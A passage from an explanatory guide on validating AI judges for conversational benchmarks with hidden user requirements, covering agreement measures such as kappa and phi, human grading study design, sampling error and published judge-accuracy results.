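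A false fail has a milder effect. The item stays open, the simulated user keeps steering towards it, and the assistant gets more chances to pass. This usually adds only a few turns, unless the conversation reaches its turn limit. InfoQuest's loop therefore tends to correct false fails but not false passes, which would push scores upwards.

In Jin and colleagues' website interviews, the simulated client's answers depend on the judge's verdicts, so a wrong verdict can be self-fulfilling. If the judge wrongly decides that the interviewer has asked about a requirement, the client answers as if it had, and the interviewer learns something it never asked about. If the judge overlooks a real question, the client may withhold the answer.

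Regrading saved transcripts with a better judge would correct the verdicts but not the conversations, which might have gone differently with correct verdicts. To measure this effect, a tester could copy a conversation just after a verdict, reverse that verdict in one copy, let both continue, and have people grade the two endings. De Oliveira and colleagues report no such experiment. A simpler design withholds the verdicts from the simulated user and grades the conversation afterwards, but it loses the hints and the early stop.

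### Checking the outcome in code

Some benchmarks avoid using a judge by having the assistant change something that a program can inspect. In *τ-bench*, the assistant books flights or changes orders in a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the assistant's replies for any information the customer needed. A laptop benchmark could similarly have the assistant place the order, then check that the price is at most 600 euros.

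Checking the outcome with a program removes the judge's reading errors, but not the simulated user's mistakes. If the student says that money is no object, the program will fail the 1,400-euro order just as the judge did. The check also works only if someone has specified the right outcome. For its telecom tasks, *τ²-Bench* automatically checks that the intended solution fixes the problem and that the problem persists until every step is complete.

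A final state shows whether the assistant acted on a requirement, but not whether it asked. An assistant that always orders the cheapest laptop would pass without asking. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which also scores final states, notes that this method ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Yao and colleagues point out that an assistant can reach the correct state without first getting the customer's confirmation. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the ToolSandbox benchmark also checks intermediate milestones and forbidden events. But a program can only check events that leave a trace in the data, so this approach doesn't work for InfoQuest's student, who receives only advice.

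The people in Zhou and colleagues' study often disagreed with the program. They said that 70.6% of the conversations it had failed were successful, and that 33% of those it had passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program may still have been right in some of those cases, since a customer can leave happy without noticing that the assistant changed the wrong order. But it accepts only one final state, so it may reject another acceptable solution. For hidden requirements, it makes sense to check purchases and bookings in code and leave questions about the conversation to a judge.

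### Deciding who is to blame for a disputed verdict

Researchers have traced failures to their causes by hand, with very different results. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 36 to the assistant and four to the instructions for the simulated user. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and attributed 48.9% to the assistant and 40.0% to the user. In 45 failed conversations with people, they attributed 24.5% to the assistant and 62.2% to the user. The samples differ, and the rules for assigning blame might differ too, so a tester should write those rules down first.

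*τ²-Bench* dealt with faults in the software and the tasks before it assessed the simulated user, because such faults can make the user look worse than it is. The same order works for a single disputed verdict, such as one on which the judge and a human grader disagree:

1. **Checklist.** Two people read the item and the hidden setting without the conversation, and each writes down what would count as a yes. If their answers conflict, if the setting lacks a fact the item needs, or if a good conversation could reasonably fail the item, the checklist is at fault.
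2. **Simulated user.** They compare the user's messages with its instructions. If it broke them, they ask whether the correct verdict would have been different had it obeyed. If so, the simulated user is at fault. If it went wrong because of an earlier false verdict, the blame goes to the judge.
3. **Judge.** They answer the item themselves, first from exactly what the judge saw and then from the whole conversation. A wrong verdict counts against the judge in both cases, but if only the second reading exposes it, the remedy is to show the judge more of the conversation.
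4. **Assistant.** If none of these faults explains the dispute, the verdict stands and the result belongs to the assistant.

Applied to the laptop conversation, the procedure gives these results:

| What happened | Verdict | Charged to |
|---|---|---|
| The item requires an "affordable" laptop and the setting gives no amount | Met or not met | Checklist |
| The assistant asks about money, hears that it is no object, and recommends the 1,400-euro laptop | Price not met | Simulated user |
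| The assistant asks about money in the middle of a long paragraph | Budget question not met | Judge |
| The assistant hears "600 euros" and recommends the 1,400-euro laptop | Price not met | Assistant |

The judge and a human grader are likely to disagree only in the first and third cases. In the second, both would answer "not met", so nobody would look further. The tester should therefore put a random sample of undisputed verdicts through the same steps. The sample should include passes, because a simulated user that reveals hidden requirements without being asked produces passes that nobody has a reason to contest.

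## Measuring a judge's agreement with human graders

The procedure for disputed verdicts finds the cause of one error at a time. To learn how often a judge is wrong, a tester has to compare many of its verdicts with verdicts from people. Quicker checks, such as running the judge twice to see whether its answers change, don't measure how often it is wrong.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict on the same conversation every time. It may also agree with other judges, or with people. Its verdicts are valid if they track what the tester wants the item to measure, such as whether the assistant really found out how much the student can spend. The table shows how a useless judge, one that passes every item, performs on each of these measures.

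| Quality | How to check it | Result for a judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run the judge again on the same conversations | Perfect |
| Agreement between judges | Compare its verdicts with another judge's | Perfect, if the other judge also passes everything |
| Agreement with people | Compare its verdicts with human ones | Equal to the share of items that people pass |
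| Validity | Find out whether the verdicts change when the conversation changes in the relevant way | None |

A judge that answers yes and then no to the same question is wrong at least once, so low repeatability is evidence of errors. High repeatability is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since the judge may be making the same mistake every time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) demonstrated this in *Reliability without Validity* with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgements. Each judge picked the better of two answers. To measure repeatability, the researchers ran most of the judges three to five times on the same pairs. To measure position bias, they showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the first answer. A judge without position bias should do so half the time, because each answer comes first once.

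Repeatability and position bias are largely separate qualities in a judge. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 is perfect, but had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. The first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points from 50%, and swapping the answers changed the verdict on 19% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very repeatable (0.977), but its bias was under 4 points. Kimi K2.5 was less repeatable than most (0.917) and had almost no bias.

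These runs used a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A tester should therefore measure repeatability at the temperature the benchmark will use.

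Checklist judges are not affected by this kind of position bias, but they can be just as consistently wrong in other ways. A judge might always credit the nine generic tips with identifying campus resources, and a second judge or a human grader might make the same mistake. Agreement with people is the best general evidence of validity, but it is indirect. Grading one reply with two different user descriptions, as suggested earlier for InfoQuest, checks for this mistake without human labels.

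### Accuracy, kappa and phi

All the usual measures of agreement on yes/no items come from the same four counts. Let *a* be the number of correct passes, *b* the false fails, *c* the false passes and *d* the correct fails, with *N* verdicts in total. Accuracy is then:

accuracy = (a + d) / N

To work out the chance agreement that Cohen's kappa subtracts, assume that the judge and the human each keep their own pass rate but hand out their passes at random:

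chance = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N²

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of verdicts, with yes as 1 and no as 0:

phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Kappa and phi are 1 when the judge and the human always agree and 0 when their verdicts are unrelated. The invented judge from the first section, with 54 correct passes, 6 false fails, 12 false passes and 28 correct fails, is 82% accurate. Chance alone would produce 53% agreement, so kappa is 0.62. Phi is also 0.62.

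Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show how kappa exposes a judge that accuracy makes look good. In their example, people pass only 10 items out of 100. A judge that passes five of those ten and correctly fails the other 90 has an accuracy of 95% and a kappa of 0.64. A judge that always says no has an accuracy of 90%, which looks nearly as good, but its kappa is 0. (Its phi is undefined, because the formula divides by zero.)

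A judge's raw agreement with human graders can be much higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues tested their judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51, the highest of any judge.

Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is about one third, as reported, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, not the reported 0.48. On RewardBench, where every pair has a better and a worse answer, the average gap was only about 10 points. The MT-Bench figures are a good reason to report kappa, but they don't justify subtracting 40 points from other accuracy figures.

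Kappa, like accuracy, depends on the mix of items. The invented judge's kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.42 when it grades the weaker assistant, which meets 20 items in 100. A difference in kappa between two benchmarks may therefore reflect differences between the assistants rather than the judges.

If human graders give every item the same answer, kappa is 0 for any judge that disagrees with them even once. RewardBench had this problem because its standard loading code always put the better answer first. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend marking kappa as "not applicable" in such cases and reporting the counts, instead of dropping the case or entering a zero.

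Neither kappa nor phi distinguishes false passes from false fails. A judge might give 100 verdicts, with 5 correct passes, 90 correct fails and 5 errors. If the errors are false fails, the assistant met 10% of its items but the judge scores it at 5%. If they are false passes, it met 5% but the judge scores it at 10%. Accuracy, kappa and phi are the same in both cases, so a validation report should include the counts of correct passes, correct fails, false passes and false fails, or at least sensitivity and specificity.

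Reporting more coefficients rarely helps. Rao and Callison-Burch prove that for yes/no verdicts, phi equals Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations and the Matthews coefficient, so listing several of them repeats the same number. Kappa differs from phi only when the judge's pass rate differs from the human one, and then it is slightly closer to zero. For the weaker assistant, the judge passes 42 items and people pass 20, yet phi is 0.49 and kappa is 0.42. Printing the two pass rates side by side makes the judge's leniency much easier to see.

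A tester should also measure agreement on the benchmark's own checklist items about hidden requirements. These items differ from those in MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, and a judge's rank on one dataset may not hold on another. Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came twentieth on JudgeBench.

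### Averaging over verdicts, items or conversations

The same verdicts can give quite different kappas, depending on how the tester combines them. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a checklist with two items. One is easy to judge, with a kappa of 0.9, and 80% of the graded texts meet it. The other is hard to judge, with a kappa of 0.2, and only 5% meet it. The two kappas average 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts into one table gives a kappa above 0.8.

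The pooled figure is so high partly because a judge can get a lot of agreement just by giving each item its usual grade. Suppose the two items are whether the assistant asked what the laptop is for (usually met) and whether it asked about the budget (rarely met). A judge that always passed the first and failed the second, without reading the dialogues, would be right 87.5% of the time. Its pooled kappa would be 0.75, although its kappa on each item would be 0.

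Averaging over items avoids this, but it needs enough conversations for every item. InfoQuest has a different checklist for each of its 1,000 scenarios, so even with all twelve assistants, an item appears in only twelve conversations. A tester could group similar items and calculate a kappa for each group, such as items that require a question and items about the quality of the advice. This would also show whether the judge is better at some kinds of item than others.

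A tester can also reduce each conversation to a single result, such as whether it passed every item, and measure agreement on that. This suits iPrefBench, where one failed item fails the whole task. If a benchmark reports the average share of items passed, agreement on individual items is more relevant. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three levels when a checklist has more than a few items.

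### When the answer is "cannot assess"

Some testers let the judge answer "cannot assess". On InfoQuest, a careful judge might give that answer for the item about "new" platforms, which it cannot check. Human graders may want the same option. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a judge typically abstains because it lacks evidence, while a person typically abstains because the item is ambiguous. If people often abstain on an item, the tester should probably rewrite it.

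There are three common ways to calculate agreement when some answers are "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch apply all three to the same 100 invented verdicts, in which the judge and the human each abstain 20 times, 10 of them on the same items.

| Treatment | Verdicts counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a verdict if either grader abstained | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count "cannot assess" as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
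| Keep "cannot assess" as a third answer | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Dropping the abstentions shows how good the judge is when both graders give a verdict. If the judge abstains mainly on hard items, this will make it look better than it is, so the tester should also report how many verdicts remain. A kappa of 0.7 means much less if the judge skipped 40% of the items than if it skipped 5%.

Counting an abstention as "not met" makes sense for an item such as whether the assistant asked about the budget. If the judge has the whole conversation and can't find the question, the assistant presumably didn't ask it. This makes less sense for an item such as whether the recommended laptop costs 600 euros or less. If the assistant names a laptop without a price, the laptop may well be cheap enough, but the judge has no price to check.

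Keeping "cannot assess" as a third answer preserves the most information, but plain kappa then penalizes confusing "met" with "cannot assess" as heavily as confusing "met" with "not met". A tester who considers some mix-ups worse than others can assign a weight to each kind and report the weights. The benchmark should treat abstentions the same way in validation as when it scores assistants. Otherwise, the validation will describe a different judge from the one in use.

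### Designing the human study

Before anyone grades, the tester should write down whether "met" means asked about, learned or acted on for each item. The human graders should read the whole conversation and any hidden facts the item depends on, even if the judge sees only one exchange. Otherwise, the comparison will not reveal mistakes the judge makes because it has too little context.

Specificity depends only on the items that the assistant truly failed, and a random sample of a good assistant's conversations may contain few of them. Sending the graders more of the items that the judge failed yields more failures but overstates the judge's specificity, because the added failures are all ones it caught.

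Suppose the invented judge from the first section gives 1,000 verdicts, 660 passes and 340 fails, and people check 100 of each. They will find about 18 false passes and 82 correct fails, which suggests a specificity of 82%, when the real figure is 70%. To correct this, the tester has to weight each checked pass by 6.6 and each checked fail by 3.4, the number of verdicts each one represents. The weighted figure is 70%. In practice, graders who have read a conversation can grade all its items with little extra work, so it is easier to sample and weight whole conversations.

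The tester could also add conversations from a weak assistant, which fails more often. But a weak assistant may fail obviously, by never mentioning money, while a strong one may come close to asking about it without doing so. The judge could be good at spotting the obvious failures and bad at spotting the subtle ones, so the sample should include every kind of assistant that the benchmark will rank.

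At least two people should grade each item independently. With only one grader, the tester can't tell the judge's mistakes from the grader's. The graders should not see the judge's verdict or its written justification. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people tend to trust AI systems too much. A fluent justification could easily persuade a tired grader to agree. It is also sensible to hide the assistant's name from the graders.

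**Adjudication.** When the two graders disagree, a third person, who also doesn't see the judge's verdict, decides. The tester should keep the original verdicts and record whether one grader overlooked something or the item can be read in two ways. If people reconsider only the items on which they disagreed with the judge, the corrections can only favour the judge. Some of those human verdicts will be wrong, and correcting them raises the judge's measured accuracy, but nobody will recheck the items where the person and the judge made the same mistake.

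Comparing a judge's agreement with adjudicated human verdicts to the agreement between two graders, as testers often do, can make the judge look better than it is. Two graders who are each right on 95% of yes/no items, and whose errors are independent, will agree on only 90.5% of them, which is close to the 90.4% (kappa 0.81) that human annotators reached on RuVerBench. A judge that matches 90.5% of the adjudicated verdicts may therefore look as good as a person, but it makes almost twice as many errors as either grader. It is fairer to compare how often the judge and each grader match the adjudicated verdicts, although this still favours the graders a little because their own votes helped to settle the answers.

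Most testers try several prompts for the judge and keep the one that agrees best with people. That prompt's score will be too high, because it was partly luck that made it the best, so a held-out set is needed to measure its agreement fairly. Suppose ten prompts all have a true specificity of 80%, and the tester tries each on 30 failed items. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would on average appear to have a specificity of about 90%. Prompts for the same judge tend to make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller.

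*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model can replace a human annotator. With one standard prompt, models passed its test in 35% of cases. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the figure was 47%. Part of the increase may come from choosing the best method on the same data used for the test.

To avoid the problem, the tester sets aside part of the human-graded conversations, develops the judge's prompt on the rest, and runs only the final prompt on the part set aside. Related conversations should stay on the same side of the split, which in InfoQuest means keeping together all conversations with the same opening message.

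### How many failed items a study needs

Suppose the graders find 30 items that the assistant failed, and the judge correctly fails 24 of them, so its estimated specificity is 0.8. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 0.073, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 0.14. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94. If an assistant fails 80 of 100 items, a judge at the top of that range would wrongly pass about 5 of them, and a judge at the bottom about 27. Using the error rates to adjust benchmark scores would require a more precise estimate.

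The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it to 7 points takes 120 failed items. With five items per conversation and an assistant that fails 40% of them, that requires 60 conversations. If the assistant fails only 12%, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on InfoQuest by the judge's grades, it requires 200.

The formula doesn't work when the judge makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A judge that correctly fails all 30 items could still have a false-pass rate of nearly 10%, because a judge with that rate would make no errors on 30 items about one time in twenty.

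The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is unlikely within one conversation. If the 30 failed items come from ten conversations with three each, and the correlation between the judge's errors within a conversation is 0.3, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + 2 × 0.3), from 14 points to 18.

In a real study, nobody knows this correlation in advance. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend resampling, which accounts for it automatically. From a study with 60 conversations, the tester draws 60 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the verdicts for each conversation drawn. The tester calculates specificity for this new set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results give the range of uncertainty. Drawing single verdicts instead would make the range too narrow. If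 several assistants went through the same scenario, drawing whole scenarios is safer.

### When human graders disagree

Measuring agreement this way assumes that the human verdict is correct. But when careful people disagree about a vague item, a judge that sides with one of them is not obviously wrong.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with individual human graders instead of with a single correct answer, leaving out one grader at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have graded the same items. The tester leaves out Ana and checks, item by item, whether the judge or Ana agrees better with Ben and Carla. If Ben and Carla both say "not met", Ana says "met" and the judge says "not met", the judge wins that item. A tie counts as a win for both. The tester then does the same for Ben and for Carla.

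Because the judge is much cheaper than a human grader, Calderon and colleagues add a margin to its share of wins and ties of 10 percentage points against crowd workers, 15 against skilled annotators and 20 against experts. The judge beats a grader if its share plus the margin is significantly higher than that grader's share. It passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the graders. The test needs at least three graders and usually 50 to 100 items.

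They tested six models, now obsolete, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. Five of the six passed on the dataset most like a checklist, which asked yes/no questions about climate articles. On another dataset, where the models graded emotional support for young people, all of them did well on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities, often those that required an understanding of emotions or context. So a judge that passes on a checklist as a whole may still be unfit for some of its items.

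The test requires the same people to grade many of the same items, which is awkward for long conversations. Omar and colleagues propose a test without this requirement. For each item, it draws three human verdicts at random and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within the mixed group is not much lower than agreement among the humans. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.80 on a scale like kappa's, the mixed group must reach at least 0.78. About 100 items are often enough, though more are needed when the verdicts are yes/no.

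One of the paper's datasets has known correct answers, so the test itself can be checked. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. The paper advises against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can start to pass when agreement is below about 0.1.

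Both tests assess whether a judge could replace one of several human graders. A benchmark normally replaces all of them, so no one can outvote a judge with a consistent bias. Neither test can detect a mistake that people and the judge share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes/no items, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict. If most graders credit the nine tips with identifying campus resources, a judge that does the same will pass.

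### Items with more than one reasonable answer

Sometimes a single grader can see the case for both answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from "cannot assess" because the grader has all the evidence, but the requirement's wording allows either verdict. For example, if an assistant suggests free events to a student whose budget nobody specified, a grader could defend either answer on whether it provided "budget-friendly solutions".

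If graders have to choose one answer, people and models may answer unclear items differently. Suppose that 80 of 100 items have a clear answer and 20 could go either way, and that people answer "not met" on the unclear ones. Judge A does the same but gets 10 of the clear items wrong. Judge B answers "met" on the unclear items but gets only 2 of the clear ones wrong. Judge A agrees with people on 90 items and Judge B on 78, so a tester comparing agreement would choose Judge A, although it makes five times as many mistakes on the clear items.

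Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting graders mark every answer they consider reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected by the usual method, which forces graders to choose one answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by theirs. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguishes three reasons why human verdicts vary: graders may interpret the item differently, lose concentration, or have to pick one of two answers that both seem right. Adjudication is good at removing errors caused by lost concentration, but in the other two cases it replaces two defensible answers with one.

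For a benchmark, marking both answers helps choose a judge but does not determine how many points the assistant should get. The tester could report two scores, one counting the doubtful items as met and one counting them as not met. Rewriting the items is usually better. "Did the assistant ask what the student can spend?" is much less ambiguous than "Did the assistant provide budget-friendly solutions?"

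### When graders change their criteria

Graders may also change their minds about what an item means. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners assess a model that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Two of them required the extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they rejected any answer with even one exception, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One twice gave an answer a bad grade just to stay consistent, without believing the answer was bad.

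Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before they start grading. If that is right, a study that fixes its definitions in advance might penalize a judge for following rules the graders no longer believe in. But there were only nine participants, and they were inventing criteria for their own use. Graders who apply someone else's checklist have less freedom to revise it.

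Still, writing the definitions without looking at any conversations would be unwise. One participant thought that everyone should be required to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. A tester could have the graders work through 20 conversations, discuss the difficult cases and revise the definitions. A difficult case might be the assistant that describes laptops in three price bands and asks which one suits the student. The graders then stop changing the definitions and start again with new conversations, in random order, so that any remaining drift does not affect one assistant more than another.

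Towards the end, the graders can regrade some of their first conversations without seeing their earlier verdicts. If many verdicts change, the definitions are still changing, and part of the judge's apparent error comes from the graders. The tester may also have to reconsider the definitions when a new assistant behaves in a way no earlier one did.

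## How accurately judges decide single checklist items

Recent judges agree with a human grader on about 95% of items that ask whether a medical student brought up a topic with a patient. Agreement drops to about 85% for items on what the student told the patient about the diagnosis and treatment. Physicians often disagree with each other on broader medical criteria, so no judge could match all of them.

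The direct tests of judges on hidden requirements, by Jin and colleagues and in *Useless but Safe?*, are small and give mixed results. Larger studies cover related tasks, from medical conversations to coding.

### Grading an assistant's reply

To validate HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a model's reply met one of 34 criteria, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between lenient and strict physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusual graders did not cause the disagreement.

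HealthBench reports the accuracy of its judge, GPT-4.1, as a macro F1 score. With the same counts *a* to *d* as in the formulas for kappa and phi, this is the average of two fractions:

macro F1 = ½ × [2a / (2a + b + c) + 2d / (2d + b + c)]

The first fraction measures how well the judge identifies met items, and the second how well it identifies unmet ones. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. The invented, 82%-accurate judge from the first section would score 0.81, and a judge that passed everything on HealthBench would score about 0.44. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 therefore predicted a physician's verdict about as well as another physician could, but that does not show which was right when they disagreed.

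The physicians disagreed most about seeking context, the group of criteria closest to hidden requirements. They gave different answers in 30.0% of those cases. If two physicians are equally accurate and err independently, a 30% disagreement rate means each is wrong about 18% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with either of them on only about 82% of cases.

Missing information seems to cause some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%). Graders on a hidden-requirement benchmark can read the facts that the user withheld, so they may disagree less. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if graders had that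 information.

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, got much better agreement by giving the judge a narrower question. Their benchmark has 273 conversations in which the last reply must take account of something said earlier. In one, a user planning a dinner mentions his girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. A person wrote a yes/no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the recipes contains nuts, and the judge answers it from the final reply alone.

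With these questions, the judge agreed with human raters 94% of the time. When the researchers gave it the whole conversation and a general description of success and failure, it agreed only 37% of the time. A judge that failed every reply would have agreed 77% of the time, because the six tested assistants passed only 23% of the conversations. To score as low as 37%, the judge must have passed at least half of the bad replies.

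The published pass rates imply that the judge with the specific questions had a kappa of about 0.83. It passed about 4% of the bad replies and failed about 12% of the good ones. The researchers made the question more specific and shortened the text at the same time, so we can't tell which change made the difference. Either way, the person who wrote the question had already done the hardest part by noticing that the allergy mattered.

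The item about whether the recommended laptop costs 600 euros or less works the same way, because the checklist writer has put the hidden limit into the item. To decide whether the assistant asked about the budget, however, the judge has to look for that question in the conversation.

*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 452 spoken conversations, with 1,712 yes/no items written by people. Six judges read the assistants' replies as text, and their kappas with human graders ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for o4-mini. In both benchmarks, the assistant has already received the information it needs, so the results show how well a judge recognizes a reply that meets a requirement, but not how well it recognizes that an assistant has discovered one.

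### Whether a medical student asked the question

Medical schools have long tested students by having them interview an actor who plays a patient, while an examiner ticks off the facts they elicit. The student corresponds to the tested assistant, and the actor to the simulated user.

In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and a physician grade 12 transcripts of simulated interviews about chest pain. The checklist had 55 items on what the student elicited from the patient and 19 on what the student told the patient, such as the likely diagnosis and the plan. The last two rows of the table are estimates from the published kappas and pass rates.

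| | Elicited from the patient | Told to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, ChatGPT-4o and physician | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Kappa, Gemini 3 Pro and physician | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Agreement with the physician | about 95% | about 85% |
| Share of items failed by the physician that the models passed | about 5% | about 30% |

The overall scores hide most of this difference because the models' false passes and false fails largely cancelled out. The physician passed 69% of the items on what the student told the patient, and the models passed 73% and 74%, so the models look only slightly lenient.

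The study has only 12 interviews and one medical case. A physician transcribed the recordings by hand, and the researchers removed the actors' mistakes, about one per interview, from both the transcripts and the checklists. A benchmark with an automated user would have messier conversations. With only one human grader, some of the apparent errors may be the physician's. *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation* cites a study of students' written records in which the human graders, actors who had played patients, erred on 7.2% of items and GPT-3.5 on 1%.

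*A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking* (Holderried, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2024) is even closer to a hidden-requirement benchmark. In it, 106 students typed questions to a patient played by GPT-4, and GPT-4 then judged in a separate prompt which topics had come up. That prompt included what the patient would have said about each topic, so the judge could see the hidden facts. GPT-4's kappa with one human grader was 0.83 overall but below 0.6 on eight topics, five of which are shown in the table.

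| Topic | Passed by GPT-4 | Passed by the human | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 79% | 29% | GPT-4 accepted any question about weight, while the human wanted the actual figure |
| Stomach or intestines | 69% | 18% | Overlap with the topic of bowel movements |
| Kidney | 66% | 30% | Overlap with the topic of urination |
| Infections | 21% | 35% | Unclear whether the topic covered only recent infections |
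| Metabolism | 8% | 14% | GPT-4 did not count questions about diabetes |

GPT-4 passed about 70% of the interviews that the human failed on current weight. The two graders apparently understood "met" differently, since GPT-4 gave credit for raising the topic and the human only for learning the weight. GPT-4 was stricter than the human on metabolism. Better wording would probably fix most of these items. The researchers rechecked conversations on which the graders differed and made corrections before they singled out the weak topics. Rechecking only disagreements can make the judge look better than it is.

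Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model–Based System for Medical History-Taking Training*, tested how much a judge improves when given better checklist items and instructions. They used 93 student interviews with a simulated patient, covering three medical cases with 59 to 67 items each. With a minimal prompt, the judge, DeepSeek-V2.5, was 86% to 93% consistent with teachers' grading, depending on the case.

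The researchers then split compound items, so that "persistent moderate-to-severe burning abdominal pain" became separate items for persistence, severity and type of pain. They also explained ambiguous terms, added examples and required the judge to quote the dialogue as evidence. These changes and splitting the checklist into four parts raised consistency to 92–94%.

Finally, a program checked that each quotation appeared in the dialogue and contained the expected keywords, and removed the credit if either condition failed. Consistency rose again, to between 96% and 97%. Because this check can only remove credit, the improvement suggests that the judge had been passing items without evidence.

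These percentages may be too high. The paper's formula compares the number of items the teachers credited with the number the judge credited. If the percentages come from that formula, one false pass and one false fail in the same interview would cancel out and count as perfect agreement.

Total scores can also be unreliable even when consistency on single items is high. On the case about frequent urination, the minimal prompt gave 87% consistency, but the agreement between total scores was only 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With all the improvements, that agreement was 0.92. Students with similar scores are easy to misrank, as are assistants with similar abilities.

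In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement between DeepSeek-V3 and teachers who graded 92 students. On the same kind of scale, agreement was 0.54 for gathering information and 0.29 for communication. They compared scores out of 50, not individual items. Nearly all the students did well, so there was little variation for two graders to agree on, and the ten teachers differed in strictness. The study therefore provides little evidence about accuracy on single items, but it shows the same gap between factual items and items that require more judgement.

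### Research reports and coding sessions

The most thorough test of checklist verdicts uses long documents instead of conversations. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 checklist items, each paired with an AI system's output. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word). The other 843 concern coding sessions averaging 49,400 tokens, including every message, tool call and tool result.

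Hired annotators and an internal team independently labelled every item. The researchers then settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The whole process took about 500 hours of skilled work. The table gives the balanced accuracy of both groups and some of the 18 judges against the final labels. Peng and colleagues average it over four categories of item, such as facts and numbers for reports or tool use for coding.

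| Grader | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal team | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |

Peng and colleagues give the human reference as the average of the two groups, 94.5 for reports and 90.5 for coding. The best judges seem to match both averages, but the two groups differed greatly on coding. The hired annotators, whom the researchers had selected through a pilot test and then trained, made about half as many errors as GPT-5.4, while the internal team made more than GPT-5.4. A judge that matches the human average on coding is therefore still less accurate than well-trained people.

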